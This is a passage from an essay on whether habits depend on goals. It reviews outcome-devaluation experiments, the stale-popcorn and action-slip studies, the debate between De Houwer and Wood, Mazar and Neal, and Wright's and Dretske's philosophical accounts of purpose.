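| 2 (43 people) | Coins in a game; instructions said that some now cost points | 32 or 160 trials per cue | Well below responding for valued coins after either amount |
| 3A (64 people) | Snacks; participants ate one until they wanted no more | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses | Down 0.24 presses a second after one day, 0.40 after three |
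| 3B (51 people) | Snacks; participants ate one until they wanted no more | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses | Down 1.1 presses a second after one day, 1.65 after three |

In every experiment, people responded less for the outcome that had lost its value than for the one that had not. The length of training made no reliable difference in any of them. Experiment 1B came closest (p = .062), but oddly, people with 48 trials per cue differed from those with four, while people with 96 did not. Experiment 3B also included a fast test in which each image appeared for only 0.8 seconds. Out of 27 opportunities for each snack, people pressed about 22 times for the one they wanted and fewer than three times for the other, again regardless of how long they had trained.

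These failures make Tricomi's result look fragile, particularly as it came from a small sample. They don't show that people can't form habits through repetition, because three days is short compared with the 66 days that a new everyday habit took to form, on average, in a diary study that de Wit and colleagues cite.

Slow tests may also conceal habits. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues in which people practised four pairings of a cue and a response for either one session or four days. The researchers then changed the correct response for two of the cues. People who had practised longer mistakenly gave the old response more often, but only when they had very little time to prepare. Someone who passes a devaluation test without time pressure may therefore have formed a habit and be suppressing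 it.

Researchers can also study strong habits that people already have. In *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits*, Ceceli, Myers and Tricomi (2020) asked 50 students to press a key at one colour of traffic light and hold back at another. Those who saw red and green lights were better at holding back when red meant stop than when green did. For blue and purple lights, which had no established meaning, it made no difference which colour meant stop. In later experiments, telling people how well they were doing didn't remove the effect of the familiar colours, but combining this feedback with a payment did. The researchers changed which response was correct, rather than the value of an outcome, so this test is related to the devaluation test but not the same. The results suggest that a long-established response can interfere with what someone is trying to do, and that a strong enough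 incentive can suppress it.

### Stale popcorn

The best-known evidence from outside the laboratory is a study by Neal and colleagues (2011), who gave people watching films in a local cinema either fresh or stale popcorn. People with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more than those with a weak habit, even when the popcorn was stale and they disliked it. De Wit and colleagues add that habit strength did not predict how much stale popcorn people ate in a meeting room.

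Unlike in a standard devaluation test, the participants could taste the popcorn as they ate, which repeatedly reminded them that it was bad. It is therefore hard to explain their persistence as a failure to notice. The study also differs from a standard test because the researchers relied on people's reports of their habits instead of creating the habits themselves. People who often eat popcorn at the cinema may differ from others in more than habit. They might, for example, want something to do with their hands during a film. The comparison with the meeting room makes a general fondness for popcorn an unlikely explanation, but people may still have a purpose for eating it that applies only at the cinema.

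### When the outcome hasn't lost its value

A devaluation test works only if the outcome has lost its value for the individual. If it hasn't, the individual may keep acting because they still want it, and the experimenter will mistake a goal-dependent act for a habit.

Two further attempts to replicate Tricomi's experiment, by Pool and colleagues and by Gera and colleagues, highlighted this problem. Neither found an effect of longer training. But when the researchers sorted participants by how much they had adjusted their pressing for the snack they had just eaten, they found that most people in both training groups had barely changed it. Both teams suggested that one day of the task is enough to create habits, so further training made no difference.

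Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack. Participants knew that nobody would make them eat what they earned and that they could save it for later. Some might have stopped eating early out of embarrassment or to finish sooner. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with money. After excluding people who hadn't learned which image went with which reward, they had 107 students, 55 of whom trained for one day and 52 for three. Pressing keys earned pictures of diamonds and gold bars, and both added equally to a payment of up to €15. Participants then received a message saying that acquiring one of the two would now reduce their money. No rewards appeared in the test that followed.

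Pressing for the devalued reward fell sharply in both groups, and the groups did not differ significantly in how selectively they adjusted (p = .166). The analysis divided people into 71 who were clearly sensitive to the change and 36 who were less so, although the researchers had predicted a single goal-directed group. Most of the 36 had also adjusted to some extent. The proportion of people who were clearly sensitive was higher after three days of training (77%) than after one (56%), the opposite of what we would expect if training were building a habit that showed up in the test.

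The less sensitive participants also rated the devalued reward as more pleasant than the others did. Across the whole sample, the bigger the difference in how much people liked the two rewards, the more selectively they adjusted (ρ = .32, where 1 would be a perfect match in rank order). Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed the data from the two snack experiments and found a weaker version of the same relation (ρ = .20 and .28). The drop in people's hunger did not predict their pressing, which seems to have depended on whether they still liked that particular food.

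This is good evidence that weak devaluation accounts for some apparent habits, but correlations of this size leave most of the variation between people unexplained. The researchers did not plan these analyses and included no group tested with snacks, so the change from food to money might have altered how people approached the task. Using a loss raises a deeper problem, because it gives people a reason to stop as well as removing a reason to act. Given plenty of time, someone with a real habit could notice the cost and hold back. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues acknowledge that a self-paced test allows this. Their design therefore reduces the risk of mistaking goal-directed behaviour for a habit, but makes real habits easier to miss.

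The same devaluation can also have a stronger or weaker effect depending on when people have to face the outcome. *Expected Value of Control* describes two experiments in which people worked for lemonades while seeing symbols associated with each drink. At first, a symbol made people work harder for its lemonade, but the researchers then made one lemonade taste bad. When participants had to drink their earnings straight away, the symbol for that lemonade no longer had any effect. When they could take their earnings away in bottles, the effect disappeared at first but returned later in the test. A response that seems unaffected by a mild change in value may therefore still change in response to a more pressing one.

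### Other ways to misread the test

A person may fail to notice that the outcome has changed, or notice but fail to apply that knowledge. In de Wit and colleagues' coin game, six of the 43 participants appeared to have misunderstood the instructions, though excluding them did not change the result. In everyday life, people rarely check for such mistakes. Suppose the newspaper buyer forgets on Monday that she subscribed the night before. She might pick up the paper because she wants to read it and thinks she needs to buy it. Her act would then depend on her old goal and an outdated belief. If the cue had triggered the purchase directly, she would have bought the paper whether she remembered or not. Reminding her as she reaches for it would help distinguish these explanations, but if she stopped, she might just have overridden a habit.

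Calculations can mislead as well. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues followed earlier researchers in scoring each participant as follows:

- adjustment = (change in pressing for the valued outcome) − (change in pressing for the devalued outcome)

Two people can get very different scores even if both keep pressing for the valued outcome at their usual rate and stop pressing for the devalued one altogether. If the first used to press three times a second, her score is 3. If the second used to press once every five seconds, his score is 0.2, close to the zero expected of a pure habit. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found real cases like the second, in which the analysis had classed people as insensitive although they never pressed for the devalued outcome during the test.

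Control can also change with the setting. Bouton argues that habits are not permanent, and that learning a habit suppresses goal-directed control without erasing it. Goal-directed control can return if the animal moves to a different context or receives unexpected rewards. Habits also depend more on context than goal-directed actions do. If the newspaper buyer walks past the rack in an unfamiliar café the morning after subscribing, that doesn't show that the news was controlling her purchases in the old one. The unfamiliar café may lack the cue for her habit, or may have restored goal-directed control. A test should keep the usual cues in place, because it only shows what controls the behaviour under the conditions of the test.

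### Butterfill's puzzle

The rats in Dickinson's experiment pressed less for the devalued food, but they did not stop. Butterfill (2022) asks in *Lecture 02* why devaluation affected the pressing if it was habitual, and why the rats kept pressing for food they no longer wanted if they were pressing to get food.

He answers that "habitual" and "goal-directed" describe processes, and that both kinds of process can influence the same action, so it's a mistake to classify the action as one or the other. The drop in pressing indicates a goal-directed process, and the pressing that remains indicates a habitual one. This removes the apparent contradiction and usefully corrects the way people talk about habits. The newspaper buyer's purchase may also reflect both kinds of process.

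But the inference from what remains to a habit needs a further premise, that the food had lost all its value. Some simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a rat presses h + gv times a minute, where h is the contribution of habit, g is the strength of goal-directed pressing and v is what the food is now worth to the rat, from 0 to 1. It presses 10 times a minute when v is 1 and four times a minute after devaluation. There are at least two ways to get these figures:

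- The food is now worthless (v = 0), with h = 4 and g = 6. Habit produces all the remaining presses.
- The food has kept some of its value (v = 0.4), with h = 0 and g = 10. The goal produces all the remaining presses.

To decide between these, experimenters need a measure of v that is separate from response rates, such as how much of the food the rat will still eat. *Expected Value of Control* notes that devaluation in such experiments was typically incomplete. It also suggests that the rat may make the remaining presses to check whether the lever has started working again. In 2016, Dickinson wrote that he and his colleagues had "speculated" that these presses were habitual.

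Even if habit does produce the remainder, it could combine with goal-directed control in different ways. Both processes might contribute to every press. Or, as *The Minor Puzzle* mentions, some presses might be habitual and others goal-directed, with only the habitual ones continuing after devaluation. An average can also hide differences between individuals. If six rats out of ten stop altogether and four carry on as before, the group's pressing falls by 60%, although no single rat shows a mixture of the two processes. Something similar may have happened in De Wit and colleagues' first experiment. The average reduction was 74%, but the standard deviation was 39 percentage points, which suggests that many people stopped almost completely while a few hardly changed.

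### What each result supports

If the behaviour drops as soon as the outcome loses its value, and drops more than in a suitable control, then the agent knows what the act produces and that knowledge affects whether it acts. This is strong evidence that the goal can control the behaviour, but weaker evidence that it was producing the behaviour all along. The newspaper buyer may have bought the paper out of habit for years, with her interest in the news only a standing goal, until remembering her subscription made her stop and think. A test under time pressure would help, since she would have less chance to override a habit.

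If the behaviour continues unchanged, the original goal is probably not controlling it in that setting, provided that the agent no longer values the outcome, has noticed the change and knows what the act used to bring about. These conditions need checking for each individual. Continued behaviour is also evidence only about the outcome that lost its value. If the man who checks his email when work gets difficult keeps checking after he loses interest in the job offer, he may still be doing it for relief. Because continued behaviour doesn't show directly that a cue is producing the response, it helps to have a positive sign of habit as well, such as a response that appears with its own cue and not with others. *Stimulus control of habits* reports both signs in rats, which kept responding after devaluation in a cue-specific way.

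If the behaviour drops but doesn't stop, the goal accounts for at least part of its usual rate. The remaining behaviour could come from a habit, from some value the outcome still has, or from a few individuals whose behaviour hasn't changed. The most informative next step is to make the devaluation stronger and measure each individual's response again. If the remaining behaviour decreases as the outcome becomes less attractive, the goal was probably producing some of it. If it stays the same in individuals who clearly reject the outcome, a habit becomes more likely, though they may still be acting for some other goal.

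## Ruling out hidden and substitute goals

People can lose interest in the outcome that started a habit but keep acting for another goal. The man with the inbox, for example, may now check it for relief. The other goal could have been present but unnoticed from the start, or it could have replaced the first one after that lapsed. In either case, a devaluation test aimed at the original outcome would not detect it.

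### The case for a goal behind every habit

Arie Kruglanski and Ewa Szumowska argue in *Habitual Behavior Is Goal-Driven* (2020) that habits, like other goal-driven acts, respond to how much the person values the outcome and how likely she thinks the act is to produce it. Habits may adjust more slowly, which they attribute to people paying less attention to the consequences of what they do routinely. When a habit persists long after it has stopped serving its original goal, they think it has probably become attached to a different one.

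Slow adjustment alone doesn't favour the inattention explanation, since a response based on a cached value also weakens gradually. If inattention is the explanation, someone who notices what her habit now brings about should adjust immediately. But a person with a goal-independent habit might also stop then by suppressing the response.

De Houwer, Moors and their colleagues reach a similar position by criticising the tests. In *Kicking the habit*, De Houwer, Tanaka and colleagues (2018) set two conditions for a valid test of habit. It must be sensitive enough to detect a goal's influence, and it must target the outcomes that might control the behaviour. They applied the second condition to a game used by de Wit and colleagues. Players press keys to produce pictures of fruit, some of which are worth points. The experimenters later announce that certain fruits no longer earn points, and they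 infer a habit if someone keeps pressing the keys that produced those fruits.

De Houwer and colleagues suspected that people were pressing for the points and paying little attention to the fruit. Such people couldn't use information about the fruit, because they wouldn't remember which key produced which fruit. So in three experiments, the researchers told participants that the responses that had earned points no longer would, and that the alternatives now would. Participants switched responses, even on the items most likely to produce habits. This is good evidence that participants knew about an outcome that could have controlled their responses, though they may have used that knowledge only to override a habit.

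De Houwer later suggested a substitute goal for the cinema-goers who kept eating stale popcorn. People who always eat popcorn at the cinema may feel that a visit is incomplete without it, and so put up with the taste. This would also explain why they didn't keep eating it in a meeting room, where there was no cinema visit to complete.

Wood, Mazar and Neal reply that if these people had valued the stale popcorn, they would plausibly have reported liking it more, and they didn't. This reply isn't strong, because someone can dislike the taste of popcorn and still feel that watching a film should include it. In a more useful second cinema experiment, Neal and colleagues had some people eat with their dominant hand and others with their non-dominant hand. Habitual popcorn eaters disregarded staleness only when they used their dominant hand. De Houwer's proposed goal of a complete cinema visit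 doesn't predict this result, because even if such a visit requires popcorn, it doesn't require eating with a particular hand. Kruglanski and Szumowska could still answer that using the non-dominant hand made people pay attention to what they were eating.

### Can anyone test the general claim?

Wood, Mazar and Neal's main objection is that the claim that all behaviour is goal driven cannot be refuted, because however many goals researchers rule out, a defender of the claim can always propose another. They quote De Houwer's own description of an "irrefutable claim that the behavior must be mediated by some type of goal".

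In the original passage, however, De Houwer warns against that claim. He writes that if further studies don't support an explanation like the cinema one, researchers should be willing to accept that the behaviour is habitual. His proposal can be tested, as can any other that names a specific goal. The objection applies only to the general claim that some goal or other produced the act, because ruling out any finite number of goals would not disprove that claim.

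Ruling out specific goals can make even the general claim that some goal is involved improbable. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 40% chance that the newspaper purchase is a response to a cue with no goal involved, a 30% chance that the buyer wants the barista's company, a 20% chance that she wants the crossword, and a 10% chance that she has some goal nobody has thought of. If good tests rule out the company and the crossword, the two remaining possibilities keep their ratio of 40 to 10. The probability that no goal is involved therefore rises to 80%, and the probability of an unknown goal rises to 20%.

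This reasoning depends on whether the tests could have detected the two named goals. It also depends on the observer's prior beliefs. Someone who is certain that all behaviour serves a goal assigns zero probability to the cue acting alone, so no result will change her mind.

Wood, Mazar and Neal also point out that people with weak habits do adjust in these experiments. If goals alone explain the results, people with strong habits must be pursuing different goals from people with weak ones. Yet on the researchers' measures, the two groups had similar goals in the popcorn study and in an experiment with carrots and M&Ms. Defenders of the goal account therefore have to explain why practice would give people a new goal as well as a stronger habit. De Houwer's suggestion about the cinema is one attempt, since a custom can become valuable through repetition.

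### Is a cue–response link easier to refute?

The claim that a cue directly produced the act has some of the same problems. De Houwer notes that calling behaviour "stimulus-driven" means claiming both that a stimulus causes the behaviour and that no representation of a goal comes in between. Researchers can check the first claim by presenting the stimulus and then removing it. The second is much harder to establish, because they can't observe goals and have to infer that something unobserved has no effect. So anyone who claims that an act is a habit in this sense also has to rule out goals, and they can't rule out every possible goal, just as Wood, Mazar and Neal's opponents can't list them all.

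Explaining behaviour by an unspecified cue is also as flexible as explaining it by an unspecified goal. If the newspaper buyer still buys a paper in a different café, a habit theorist can say that the cue was the coffee, the time of day or whatever she did just before. If she stops buying it as soon as she subscribes to the phone edition, the theorist can say that she had the habit but overrode it. Her behaviour would then count as evidence of habit whether or not it persisted.

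A further problem is that behaviour without a goal need not come from a cue–response link. De Houwer describes other ways a stimulus could produce a response without a goal. A person might store each past occasion as a separate memory, and a similar situation might retrieve those memories and the responses they contain. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* describes an experiment on this idea in which the recency of a response predicted people's behaviour better than its frequency. But most experiments on habit hold recency constant, so recency is unlikely to explain their results.

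A claim about a particular cue is much easier to test. If ordering coffee triggers the purchase, she should make the purchase wherever she orders coffee, and stop making it if she drinks tea instead. Goal and habit explanations can be compared fairly only when the proponents of each specify what they think produced the act.

### Direct tests for unnoticed goals

Researchers have tried to detect unconscious goals by measuring them indirectly or by activating them. They usually activate a goal with a prime, a word or picture that brings an idea to mind without the person realising its purpose.

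In *Habits as Knowledge Structures*, Henk Aarts and Ap Dijksterhuis (2000) gave some students a reason to travel, such as attending a lecture, and then measured how quickly the students responded to cycling as a way of getting there. Having a reason to travel made habitual cyclists faster, but not students who seldom cycled. The goal of travelling seems to have brought cycling to mind for the habitual cyclists, which suggests a link between habits and goals.

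Wood, Mazar and Neal describe a study of runners with a different result. Neal and colleagues (2012) flashed the names of places where frequent runners usually ran, too briefly for them to notice, and the runners then detected the words "running" and "jogging" faster. Primes based on the runners' own reasons for running had this effect only on occasional runners, who presumably still had to motivate themselves.

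The two results may be compatible. The goal of attending a lecture includes a destination, the lecture hall, so thinking about a lecture there could call up the familiar journey. A reason for running, such as staying healthy, isn't tied to one place. Both experiments also measured how quickly an idea came to mind, and an idea can come to mind without affecting what anyone does.

Other tests looked at behaviour, or at reports of it:

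| Behaviour | How the researchers measured or activated a possible goal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Watching TV and recycling (1998) | How quickly people could report their attitude to the behaviour | People with strong habits continued whether or not their attitude came readily to mind |
| Speaking loudly at sports stadiums (2012) | A standard procedure for activating unconscious goals about speech volume | No effect on people who had the habit |
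| Choosing carrots over M&Ms (2016) | An indirect measure of how much people liked each food | People with extensive training kept choosing carrots whatever their score |

The carrot experiment, by Lin and colleagues, has the most informative design. Hungry participants learned to choose carrots when an abstract image appeared on the screen, and some practised this much more than others. The researchers then offered them a choice between carrots and M&Ms. People with extensive practice were more likely to choose carrots when the image was present than when it was absent, while people with little practice tended to choose M&Ms either way. A general wish to eat healthily can't easily explain this, because that wish should have been there with or without the image. A goal theorist would have to say that the image activated a goal, such as doing what had been right in training. Measuring how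 much people liked carrots wouldn't detect that goal.

Wood, Mazar and Neal also cite research on Facebook, where a wish for approval would be the obvious motive for posting. Occasional users posted more when other people responded with likes and reactions, but frequent users didn't. When the company redesigned the site in 2008, frequent users posted less, although occasional users posted more. If a goal was behind the frequent posting, it would have to be one that other people's approval doesn't serve and that a redesign can disrupt.

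These findings make some of the most likely hidden goals less plausible, but independent replication would help a good deal, because Wood or her collaborators carried out all of these studies except the one on cycling. The priming studies also have a weakness, as Christine Harris and colleagues (2013) tried twice to reproduce a well-known finding that reading words about achievement improves people's performance on a demanding task, and failed both times. Wood, Mazar and Neal instead cite a 2021 meta-analysis that concluded that primed achievement goals work much like conscious ones.

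If primes often fail to activate goals, then finding that a habit doesn't change in response to a prime is only weak evidence that the habit doesn't depend on a goal. The experiment with runners partly guards against this problem, because the goal primes did affect occasional runners. The result on speech volume needs the same check, showing that the procedure changes how loudly people speak when they don't have the habit.

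### The argument from variable means

Wood, Mazar and Neal also make an argument that doesn't require researchers to activate a goal. It builds on the contrast in flexibility that Wood and Neal drew in 2007. If people pursuing a goal choose whichever means has the highest expected value, they should switch when a better one becomes available, whereas a habit should keep producing the same response.

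Suppose the man with the inbox gets relief from work 60% of the time when he checks his email and 90% of the time when he takes a short walk. The two take equally long, and he values the relief at 1 in either case. The expected value of each is then:

- checking email: 0.6 × 1 = 0.6
- taking a walk: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

If he knows this and is acting for relief, he should take the walk. If he keeps opening his inbox, relief becomes a less likely explanation.

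The test is fair only if the man knows about the alternative and it is clearly better. Comparing options takes effort, so a person with an active goal may reasonably stick with a familiar means that works well enough. Varied behaviour doesn't prove that he has a goal, since he might have one habit of checking email at his desk and another of walking when he passes the door.

Hassin and colleagues (2009) found some support for the link between goals and flexibility. They primed some participants with an achievement goal, then gave everyone a task in which the correct choices changed several times without warning. The primed participants adapted, while the others persisted with choices that had worked earlier. However, the general uncertainty about priming applies to this experiment too, and the persistence it measured developed within one task rather than over months of repetition.

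The argument is harder to apply to goals that only one response can serve. Someone who wants cash from a machine has to enter one particular number, so her behaviour will be rigid even if a goal is guiding it. But the outcome she wants is still separate from the act of entering the number. If she knows the machine has run out of cash, an active goal gives her no reason to enter it.

A goal can also be specific for personal reasons. Suppose the newspaper buyer buys the paper because her father always did, and she might never tell anyone this. Neither the phone edition nor another newspaper would do, so if observers offered her these substitutes, her refusals would look like habit. But if the café had sold out, she would try the next shop, and she would probably look for the paper on holiday too. A habit that depends on the café counter wouldn't lead her to do either. When a goal can be met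 in only one way, observers can change the circumstances instead and see whether the person still finds a way to do it.

The hardest goals to test are those that consist only of giving the response. In the Stroop effect, people trying to name the colour of a printed word can't help reading it, even when it names a different colour. Kruglanski and Szumowska suggest that these people have a "well-entrenched goal to read the word". This goal has no separate outcome to devalue, and there is no other means of achieving it to offer. The blogger Neuroskeptic (2020), in *Are There Purposeless Behaviors?*, asks whether this account makes any prediction that an account without a goal doesn't.

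A goal to read the word could yield a prediction if the goal is an outcome that the person represents and values. Someone who values reading the word should make some effort to read it when it is blurred or partly covered, whereas someone for whom the word merely triggers reading should be content to leave it unread. If defenders of the goal don't accept any such prediction, then by "a goal to read the word" they mean only the tendency to read it.

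### Action slips

In an action slip, someone means to do one thing but absent-mindedly does something more familiar. Wood, Mazar and Neal cite a study in which people reported six or seven slips a week. Slips are a particularly good test of the goal account because the behaviour conflicts with the person's current goal.

A driver sets out for the shop and ends up at work. Kruglanski and Szumowska explain such cases as a conflict between two goals. On their account, getting into the car activates the usual goal of driving to work, which determines where the driver goes unless he exerts enough control to suppress it. Neuroskeptic objects that this only replaces stimulus-triggered behaviour with a stimulus-triggered goal. He does find a goal more plausible here than in the Stroop effect, since the driver is at least heading to a destination.

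The two accounts could predict the same behaviour on an ordinary morning with clear roads, but a road closure would help to distinguish them. If the goal of getting to work is active, a driver who finds the usual road closed should look for another way to work. If each junction simply triggers the next turn, the closure should interrupt the sequence, and she is likely to remember the shop.

Kruglanski and Szumowska also give the example of a professor who tries to enter his building by the door he has used for years, although he knows it is closed for renovation. On their view, as Wood, Mazar and Neal describe it, a residual goal to use the old entrance has overridden his goal to use the new one. But when he discovers his mistake, he goes to another door. If he had valued using the old one, we would expect some sign of it, such as trying the handle again or asking for a key. More likely,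 he wanted to get inside. That goal could explain why he was walking towards the building, but not why he chose the closed door.

In *A Goal-Directed Account of Action Slips*, Buabang, Koester and colleagues (2021) propose that people slip because they rely on old information about what an action achieves. This explanation fits the professor better. He wants to get in and for a moment acts on his earlier knowledge that this door will let him in. The same explanation works for someone who enters an old password, or for the driver in *Conflicted between Goal-Directed and Habitual Control, an fMRI Investigation* who means to go to a new office and ends up at the old one. It works less well for the driver who meant to go shopping. The road to work still leads to work, so her information is accurate, and a goal theorist has to explain why she acted as if she wanted to go to work.

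Buabang and colleagues tested their proposal by teaching people four combinations of a stimulus, a response and an outcome, over either one day or four. They then reversed two of them. After longer training and under time pressure, people made more slips and more often reported the old outcomes that matched those slips.

This result fits the proposal, but it doesn't establish that the old information caused the slips. Long practice could separately strengthen a cue–response link and a memory of the old outcome. People might also infer the outcome from the response they had just given. The goal account also has trouble explaining cases in the same data where participants gave a well-practised response correctly while reporting the wrong goal. If information about outcomes had been producing their responses, those responses should have been wrong too.

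### The dispute over reaction times

Wood, Mazar and Neal argue that the experiments in *Kicking the habit* contained signs of habit that the original analysis missed. If the familiar response still came to mind after the points changed, people would have had to suppress it, which should have slowed them down even when they answered correctly. So Wood, Mazar and Neal obtained the reaction times from all three experiments and compared those for the items designed to encourage habits with those for the other items.

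Participants were slower on the habit items (b = 103.54 milliseconds, 95% CI 64.40 to 142.68). The model coded the two kinds of item as 1 and −1, so the difference between them is twice that coefficient. The difference shrank with practice, falling on these figures from about 200 milliseconds at the start of the test to almost zero by the last of its 36 trials.

The delay could come from suppressing a habit, but it could also come from the habit items being confusing. These items were incongruent, meaning that the same fruit served as the cue for one key and as the result of pressing the other. Such an item is confusing even for someone who chooses entirely by outcome. Wood, Mazar and Neal acknowledge other limits, including that everyone had practised all the items extensively.

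De Houwer, Buabang and colleagues (2023) responded in *Reasons to Remain Critical About the Literature on Habits*. They call the reanalysis misleading and report that a finer-grained analysis of the same data supports goal-directed accounts. They also argue that Wood, Mazar and Neal dismissed those accounts too easily.

An experiment by Luque and colleagues (2020) avoids part of the problem by varying the amount of training. People took longer to switch to a new response after more training, after larger rewards and when they had trained under time pressure. This is better evidence that practice strengthens the old response, but it doesn't show how that response comes to mind, since practice could also strengthen the memory of what the response used to achieve.

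More recent experiments suggest that slips depend less on long practice than they once seemed to. In *Action Slips in Food Choices* (2023), Katie Wood, Tina Seabrooke and Chris Mitchell introduced a task in which people learned to move a joystick one way when the screen turned green, to earn jellybean points, and the other way when it turned blue, to earn Pringles points. In the test, a picture showed which food was available, and the colour only signalled when to move. People still made more mistakes when the colour had been paired with the other food.

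Wood and Mitchell (2025), in *Action Slips*, gave 66 people 240 training trials on this task and another 66 people only 24. Both groups made more mistakes when the colour conflicted with the available food, and the length of training did not detectably change this effect (p = .323). But after short training, the effect appeared only when people had little time to prepare. In a separate experiment with 62 people, they showed both foods and put a cross through the one that no longer earned points. The effect of the colour was not statistically significant in this experiment (p = .078).

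Wood and Mitchell conclude that these findings challenge the view that slips come from cue–response habits. The result with 24 trials is hard to reconcile with the view that such habits form only slowly. It is easier to reconcile with the idea that a cue can produce a response directly, because a link might form quickly, or a recent memory might have the same effect. The evidence from the crossed-out food is also weak, since a Bayesian analysis favoured no effect by only about two to one, and the researchers had added a leaderboard that may have made people try harder. In both experiments, they excluded anyone who scored below 80% at test, which removed people who had misunderstood the instructions but may also have removed those who slipped most.

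In this task, green might also make someone think of jellybeans, and that thought might then trigger the movement that used to produce them. Getting jellybeans need not be the person's goal, since they may not want any at that moment. So evidence that people think of an old outcome when they slip doesn't establish that they are pursuing it.

### When to believe in a hidden goal

A proposed goal is more credible if someone named it before seeing the results. De Houwer proposed his explanation of the popcorn study after the findings were known, so they give it little support. It is still reasonable to test in a new experiment. Researchers could ask people entering a cinema how much popcorn matters to the visit, then see whether their answers predict who eats stale popcorn.

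Researchers also need to measure the goal separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain, and asking people why they act isn't enough. Mazar and Wood asked coffee drinkers how much habit and tiredness each drove their coffee drinking, then had them report their tiredness, surroundings and coffee drinking eight times a day for a week. Habit and tiredness had similar effects, but people rated tiredness as much more influential, even when paid to be accurate. In *Habits, Goals, and Effective Behavior Change*, Wood suggests that this tendency might also explain why some researchers still believe that habits depend on goals. That may be so, but people can be biased towards seeing goals and still be right about a particular one.

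Finally, the goal has to predict something that a cue–response link does not. For the man with the inbox, the two explanations could differ as follows:

| Change | If he checks his email for relief | If difficult work triggers the checking directly |
|---|---|---|
| He learns that a short walk is more relaxing | He walks, and checks less | He goes on checking |
| His email stops working | He looks for another kind of break | He tries the inbox, then goes back to work |
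| He hears that his inbox is full of complaints | He avoids it before reading any of them | He opens it anyway, at least for a while |

If his behaviour matches the middle column, relief is a good explanation, even if he has never thought of it. If it matches the last column, and he has had little chance to override the response, relief is probably no more in control of the checking than the job offer is. He might still have another goal, but anyone who proposes one should be able to fill in the middle column for it before he next opens his inbox.

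## Whether a behaviour's history gives it a purpose

Suppose careful testing has ruled out every goal anyone could think of. The newspaper buyer no longer wants the news, the barista's company or the crossword, and ordering coffee is enough to make her pick up a paper. Many people would still say that she buys it to get the news. They may mean only that this is why people usually buy newspapers, or they may mean that her own purchase has this purpose because of how she came to make it. Several philosophical theories support the second, stronger claim, but they need some adapting to fit a habit because they were developed mainly to explain the functions of organs or the influence of thoughts on behaviour.

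### Wright's condition

The philosopher Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s that an act can have an end even if nobody has that end in mind. As Koons (1998) states the condition, which he also attributes to Charles Taylor, a behaviour B occurs for the sake of an end G just in case:

- B tends to bring about G
- B occurs because it tends to bring about G

The second clause excludes accidental results. Buying the paper also tends to leave ink on the buyer's fingers, but that isn't why she buys it. The clause explains this kind of act by its past effects, so no single purchase has to be explained by the news that follows it. Earlier purchases brought her news, which led her to repeat them until the coffee routine could trigger the next one.

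Neither clause is about what anyone wants. If the buyer subscribes to the phone edition and loses interest in the printed paper, buying the printed paper still tends to bring her news, and she still has the habit because it brings her news. On Wright's condition, the purchase still occurs for the sake of the news.

The case is harder if the publisher keeps the paper's title but replaces the news with puzzles and advertisements. Buying the paper no longer tends to bring her news, so the first clause is false. The second is also false if we read it in the present tense, because an act can't occur on account of a tendency it doesn't have. But a historical version still holds, since she buys the paper because buying it used to bring her news.

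If a purpose depends on what a behaviour achieves now, the purchase loses its purpose on the day of the redesign, before she has opened the paper. On the historical version, the purchase keeps its purpose but no longer achieves it. This explains how she differs from a customer who has always bought the paper for its puzzles. Both do the same thing at the counter, but only her purchase no longer achieves its purpose. However, the historical version has to specify how long a purpose can last after the behaviour stops producing the result.

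Wright also meant his condition to cover deliberate action, where it faces serious objections. In *Wright on Teleological Descriptions of Goal-Directed Behavior*, Nissen (2022) denies that the consequences of intentional acts explain them as the condition requires, and argues that Wright can't account for behaviour aimed at impossible goals. If someone digs for treasure where there is none, her belief must explain why she digs, because digging there doesn't tend to produce treasure and never has. Wright's condition may fit some habits better than it fits deliberate action. If rewards strengthened the newspaper habit, its actual consequences helped to cause it, whatever the buyer believed.

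*Operant Conditioning and a Paradox of Teleology* (2022) considers Ringen's claim that some operant behaviour (behaviour shaped by its consequences) is goal-directed. The paper finds this claim consistent with Wright's analysis and with part of common sense, but it also finds that the everyday idea of goal-directedness seems closely tied to belief and desire. This is a reason to say that behaviour meeting Wright's condition has a purpose, while leaving open whether the agent has a goal.

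### Dretske on what sets up a habit

Wright's condition doesn't specify how past results affect a present act. Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) describes a mechanism for this. Ludwig's *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (1993) sets out the mechanism and then criticises it.

Dretske holds that a behaviour is a process in which an internal state causes a bodily movement, not the movement itself. McCann (2020), in *Dretske on the Metaphysics of Freedom*, illustrates this with Jimmy, who wiggles his ears. Jimmy's action is the whole process of an inner event causing his ears to move, and the movement is only part of it. We can therefore ask both why the newspaper buyer's hand moved at that moment and why her internal state makes her reach for a newspaper rather than something else.

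The answer to each question is a different kind of cause. A triggering cause starts a process, while a structuring cause explains why the system is arranged so that this trigger has this effect. When the temperature in Ludwig's house falls below 68 degrees Fahrenheit, the fall triggers the thermostat to turn on the heater. The structuring cause is the work of whoever connected the thermostat to the heater rather than to the washing machine. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004), Dretske used the example of a computer mouse. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes. The barista's greeting may trigger the newspaper buyer's purchase, but months of buying the paper explain why the greeting has that effect.

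Dretske thinks that learning can do for an animal what the electrician did for the thermostat. His account has four steps:

1. An internal state C indicates some condition F. This means that, given C and certain fixed background conditions, the probability of F is one. In the buyer, C might be a perceptual state that occurs when she is at the counter and there are newspapers on the rack.
2. While in state C, she makes a movement M, reaching for a paper, which leads to a result R, getting the news.
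3. Because C indicates F, and because M leads to R in that condition, learning makes C a cause of M. Dretske calls this recruitment.
4. C thereby acquires the function of indicating F. It now represents F, and can do so wrongly, for example when the rack contains only yesterday's papers. Dretske identifies beliefs with states of this kind.

The third step introduces desire, because getting the news can strengthen the connection only in someone who finds the news rewarding. For Dretske, a pure desire for R is the tendency to link the indicator C to the movement M when M results in R. The belief and the desire together explain why C came to cause M.

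### When the desire has gone

If the buyer stops caring about the news, she loses the tendency that Dretske identifies with her desire, so news will no longer help her learn a new response. But the link she has already formed remains, just as a heater stays connected after the electrician retires. Her former desire is still part of the structuring cause of the purchase, because it shaped her behaviour before she lost it. She therefore buys the paper because she once wanted the news, even though she no longer wants it.

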